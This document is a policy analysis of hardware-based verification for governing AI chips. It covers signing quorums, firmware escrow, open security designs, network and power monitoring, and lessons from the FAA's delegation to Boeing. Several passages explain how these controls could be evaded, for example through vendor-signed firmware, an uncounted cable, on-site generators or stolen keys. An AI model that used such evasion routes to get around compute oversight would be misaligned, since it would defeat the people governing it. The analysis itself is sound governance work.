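Petrie and Aarne estimate that building a working system from outside the industry would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the separate pieces total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting integration. If integration proved straightforward, deployment could follow in two to four years. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, which comes from the flexHEG side, proposes about $30 million in funding over three years. That would buy 600 GPUs at the $50,000 each assumed earlier, so money is hardly the obstacle.

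The $30 million would pay for a mature prototype, though, and IFP expects the industry to finish and adopt it. Petrie and Aarne also expect deployment to need substantial cooperation from designers or data-center operators. A government that paid for the prototype would show that the technology is feasible, but it would still have to negotiate with the industry over when to deploy it.

The enclosure is the least certain part. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers could probably break the best ones available today, at a cost per chip that is hard to estimate. A modern accelerator can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure must let out without leaving an opening for tools. Sealing a whole rack is easier than sealing each chip, but replacing one failed GPU may then require breaking the seal.

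### Three of three, or three of five

A body can also divide its power so that no single member can misuse or obstruct the scheme. But if three institutions must all sign each weekly approval, as Buterin proposes, any one of them can stop the world's accelerators by refusing to sign or by accident. If each fails to sign in one week out of a hundred for ordinary reasons, the chips miss an approval in about 3% of weeks, or about three times in two years.

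If there are five institutions and any three signatures are enough, two institutions can be absent without consequence. At the same failure rate, an approval would be missing about once in 100,000 weeks, provided the failures are independent. In exchange, a deliberate shutdown needs three refusals instead of one. A thief still has to steal three keys, but any of ten sets of three would work instead of only one. In general, if any *k* of *n* signatures are enough, *n* − *k* signers can be absent, and stopping the chips takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals.

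*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the flexHEG study, would require every major state or bloc to sign a change to the rules but let a majority extend the current ones. If extensions also needed every signature, one state could let everyone's firmware expire to force a concession, which would be especially dangerous if it had secretly found a way around the check on its own chips. But if too few signatures were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and quietly sign an extension of the old ones for its own data centers. The study also considers letting any one major party veto extensions for chips used in AI research, on the ground that such work should proceed only with every major party's consent, which is close to Buterin's reasoning.

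Splitting the authorization keys among several institutions reduces each institution's power but not NVIDIA's. Suppose a chip requires signatures from any three of five institutions. Its firmware contains the five public keys and the three-signature rule, and the chip loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. NVIDIA could sign a version with other keys, or with no check at all, and every chip that loaded it would no longer require the five institutions' signatures. If all five wanted a stricter check, NVIDIA could still take nine months to write it. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes a signed compute license as a decision and its enforcement in "a single artifact", which is true only if the licensor also controls the code that reads the license.

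The quorum would therefore have to cover firmware too. In the procedure Petrie and Aarne describe, the chip computes a fingerprint of the new firmware, checks each signature against its list of authorized signers, ignores duplicates, and installs the firmware once it has counted enough valid signatures.

If NVIDIA and the authorizing body must both sign any change, NVIDIA can no longer remove the check on its own, but it can still delay a repair by not signing. Adding an independent laboratory and accepting any two of the three signatures would let the body and the laboratory install a repair without NVIDIA, but it would also let NVIDIA and the laboratory install a change without the body. A safer rule would require the body's signature plus one of the other two.

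Building this in means changing a chip's permanent start-up code, so only new designs would have it, and a circuit change takes one to four years. The body and the laboratory would also need working firmware to sign, and today only NVIDIA has the source code.

### Escrow and the right to step in

Companies that depend on a supplier's software sometimes require source-code escrow. A neutral custodian holds a copy of the code and releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. Public contracts can also let the public authority step in and run the service itself. In 2018 the British government took over the east coast main line after its private operator got into financial trouble, and the trains kept running, largely because the staff and the trains stayed with the line. An authorizing body that took over NVIDIA's firmware would have the files but not the people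 who wrote them.

A useful deposit would contain the source code, the tools to build it, the test records, and the reference values for identifying genuine firmware. The body should regularly compile the code and compare the result with the firmware NVIDIA ships, since an old or incomplete copy would be little use in an emergency. Once a year, an outside team could build a harmless update and load it on test chips.

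For chips already sold, the deposit would also have to include the signing key, because those chips accept only firmware signed with it. Escrow is the only remedy that could let the body change firmware on the installed base without NVIDIA, but it is also the most dangerous, since anyone who obtained the key could sign code for every chip that trusts it. Custodians could hold separate shares of the key, so that any three of five could sign together and none ever had the whole key. Clipper's two half-keys were a cruder version of this. Customers in Europe or China would still ask which governments appointed the custodians, and NVIDIA's warning about backdoors would apply fully.

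Storage is cheap, but a team of fifty engineers at an assumed $400,000 a year each would cost $20 million annually, mostly to rehearse work they might never do. But if the rehearsals cut the replacement time in the earlier bargaining example from 36 months to 12, the body's concession would fall from 150 to 30. The body would benefit even if it never used the deposit, as long as NVIDIA believed it could.

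That depends on a trigger that is unlikely to cause years of litigation. "No signed repair within 60 days of a confirmed serious flaw" would be harder to dispute than "failure to cooperate," although NVIDIA could still argue about what counts as serious.

### Caliptra and other open designs

Some parts of a chip need no escrow because their designs are public. The best example is Caliptra, an open-source security block for data-center chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it in 2022, and the CHIPS Alliance, an industry group for open hardware, maintains it. A chip maker builds the block into its own design, where it checks firmware at start-up and signs reports of what the chip has loaded. Caliptra can require both the vendor and the owner to sign its own firmware, so making the authorizing body a second signer in a future version would not be a large step.

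With Caliptra, an open-source design, individual firms would no longer design much of the security circuit themselves, and outsiders could look for flaws before a rule relied on it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives reasons to prefer this to adapting a company's private design. Commercial developers hurry to release chips and design against weaker attackers than a hostile state, and their buyers can't easily judge security. Open projects usually have little money, but governments could fund them cheaply.

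An open design doesn't prove that a finished chip matches it, and the designer still has to connect the block to circuits that the chip can't work without. Caliptra reports on a chip but can't stop it from computing. The firms that began the project also have a lot of influence over what the block does, so a body that wanted a license check would have to persuade them to add one or pay for a separate version.

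### A funded second supplier

When IBM built its personal computer around an Intel processor, it wanted a second supplier so that it would not depend on one chip maker. In 1982 Intel agreed to share designs with AMD, and the arrangement worked for early generations. But when Intel introduced the 386 in 1985, it refused to hand over the design. By then the computer industry depended on Intel's designs, and Intel had much less reason to keep its promise. AMD had to develop its own version, which it began selling in 1991, while the two companies fought over the contract for years.

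A public body would need the second supplier to be ready to work from the start, with its own engineers and a steady share of the orders. It could pay for a second guarantee processor or attestation service at modest cost. Intel's checking service for two NVIDIA GPUs suggests that an attestation service can be set up quickly. A second supplier of firmware for NVIDIA's chips would need NVIDIA's source code and a place in the signing rule. Funding a second accelerator designer would cost far more and help less than it seems, because an AMD chip can't replace a signature on an NVIDIA chip.

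*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that rival blocs each make their own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every device would contain both processors and lock if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one would fail unless the other had it too. The paper's rough guess is that doubling the parts might raise the security overhead from 5% to 10% of a device's cost. But because both processors must work and agree, either supplier could stop the chips by letting its own processor fail.

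### Cables, meters and inspectors

Some checks don't involve the chip designer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. A gateway on those cables would compute a hash of all traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes and reveals nothing useful about it. The auditor would receive only the hashes, while the operator kept the data. Later the auditor would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility. Technicians there would rerun the declared work and compare the results. Passive optical splitters would let the operator see everything the auditor receives, so neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other.

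Checking a random sample of records keeps the work manageable. If an operator misreports one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. They want to avoid relying on trusted chips partly because a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues found that no single technique gives enough assurance that a capable adversary hasn't tampered with a chip's design or manufacture.

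Their gateway would catch the results of hidden work as they left the building but miss hidden work whose results stayed inside. It also requires inspectors to check that there is no other cable. Rerunning AI computations exactly is a hard problem that they leave to others.

Electricity records are cruder and harder to fake. A hundred thousand accelerators at 1,200 watts each draw 120 megawatts, without counting cooling. If the authorizing body has ordered a complete pause, a meter at the substation will show whether the data center obeyed, without relying on the word of NVIDIA or the operator. Inspectors would also have to look for on-site generators, which the meter would miss. The meter is much less useful under named licenses, because a data center with some permitted customers would draw a lot of power anyway. Petrie and Aarne think finer power measurements on each accelerator could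 help identify kinds of work, and an early flexHEG prototype uses them.

Inspectors can also check the factory. The flexHEG study suggests taking apart one finished device in a thousand. If an attacker slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was inspected, rising to 95% with 3,000 chips. A few altered chips would probably get through, which matters little for a large training run but a lot if one chip is enough to steal a model.

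All these checks make the body depend instead on operators and their governments, who control physical access. The checks can detect running chips but can't stop them, so the body would still need a court, a sanction or the power company to do that.

### What the FAA let Boeing check

An understaffed authorizing body will be tempted to let a firm's own employees do the checks and only supervise them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, has long worked this way. Boeing employees, paid by Boeing, do much of the certification work on the agency's behalf. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

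He was testifying because two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading had set off software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had first designed MCAS for rare high-speed maneuvers. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. A panel of American and foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not updated its certification documents to reflect these changes, and that FAA staff knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

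Boeing employees who acted for the FAA were also under pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey published by a House committee, 39% of those who responded perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Delegation wasn't the only cause, because Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA directly about MCAS. The FAA could also threaten to ground planes, and grounding the MAX for 20 months cost Boeing billions of dollars, but the agency could use that threat only after it learned what was wrong.

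In December 2020, Congress changed how the FAA delegates work to manufacturers. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts for it and assign its own advisers to them. The law forbids managers to interfere with these employees and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including information about systems like MCAS. The agency also can't delegate certain checks on critical systems until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react.

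Progress since then has been partial. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganization had reduced opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, especially in decisions about pay and layoffs. In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it returned part of that job to Boeing, with the agency and the company issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

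An authorizing body that relied on NVIDIA's tests, or let Microsoft certify its own shutdown, would run the same risk, above all when a firm changes something after the review. It would have one advantage over the FAA, because chips that support attestation can sign a measurement of the firmware they are running. A firmware change made after approval would show up as a measurement the body had never seen. To catch such changes, the body must keep its own list of approved measurements and test each new firmware version before adding it. If NVIDIA supplies the list and updates it automatically, the signed report shows only that the chip runs what NVIDIA intended.

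### Engineers on the payroll

All of these remedies depend on people who can read firmware, judge a test or recognize an implausible schedule. With such people, the authorizing body can write its own specification and challenge a nine-month estimate.

A public agency can lose such people quickly, as BIS did in 2025. Several of its most experienced officials left that year, including Matthew Borman, a career official who had worked on export controls for decades. According to press reports, the agency lost close to a fifth of the staff who handled licensing and rules, and exporters complained of long delays. In January 2026 Congress raised its budget by more than a fifth, to about $235 million. That pays for more staff, but new hires won't know which of a company's past explanations turned out to be true.

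The usual protections against capture also make hiring harder. The engineers who know most about NVIDIA's firmware work for NVIDIA or recently did, and they can earn several times a federal salary. A long ban on returning to the industry would protect the body's independence but would also drive many of them away. The body could pay them more, or recruit from universities and independent security laboratories, whose researchers know less about a particular chip but have less reason to protect its maker.

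### The next indispensable firm

If flexHEG succeeded, every accelerator would need a guarantee processor, and some supplier would have to make it, repair its firmware and keep its keys. Ansari notes that concentrating enforcement in one such processor makes it easier to harden physically but creates a single point of failure. The supplier could use the body's dependence to extract concessions, much as NVIDIA can now. The body could best prevent this before the first order, when several firms still want the work and will accept an open design, shared signing and a tested deposit as conditions of the contract. After the first million units, it would have little leverage to demand them.

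Fabrication is harder to diversify because a second leading-edge plant takes years and many billions of dollars to build. A separate guarantee processor is smaller and simpler than a GPU, so older plants could probably make one good enough for a license check. The GPU would still come from TSMC, but this dependence is narrower than the dependence on NVIDIA because TSMC can't change chips already in use.

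Each added party also gives attackers another target. A second firmware signer has a key to steal, an escrow custodian holds the code, and an outside laboratory learns of flaws before anyone has repaired them. Petrie and Aarne suggest running several guarantee processors from different makers and using a majority vote, but they warn that this may make it easier for one compromised processor to sabotage the chip. An authorizing body has to weigh these risks against how each addition affects the replacement time. For example, a second signer with no source code or engineers adds a key to steal but doesn't shorten the wait for a repair.

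| Job | Remedy | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The body's own engineers and prototypes | Details of the chip that only its designer knows |
| Designing the security circuit | Caliptra or another open design | The designer connects it to the rest of the chip |
| Fabrication | Sample inspections; older plants for a separate guarantee processor | TSMC, for the accelerators themselves |
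| Enforcing permission | A guarantee processor in a replacement network card | Operators must install it, and the designer controls access to the GPU's memory |
| Signing firmware, future chips | A quorum of the body plus either the designer or a laboratory | The designer still writes nearly all the code |
| Signing and patching, chips already sold | Escrowed source code, a split signing key and a right to step in | The designer must keep the deposit current, and its engineers know more than the files show |
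| Checking attestations | A second checker with the body's own list of approved firmware | The designer supplies the firmware and its first measurements |
| Detecting chips that run without permission | Power records, network taps and inspections | Operators and governments control access to the site |
| Reviewing changes after approval | Delegated checkers whom the body approves and protects | The firm knows about a change first, unless the chip's signed report reveals it |
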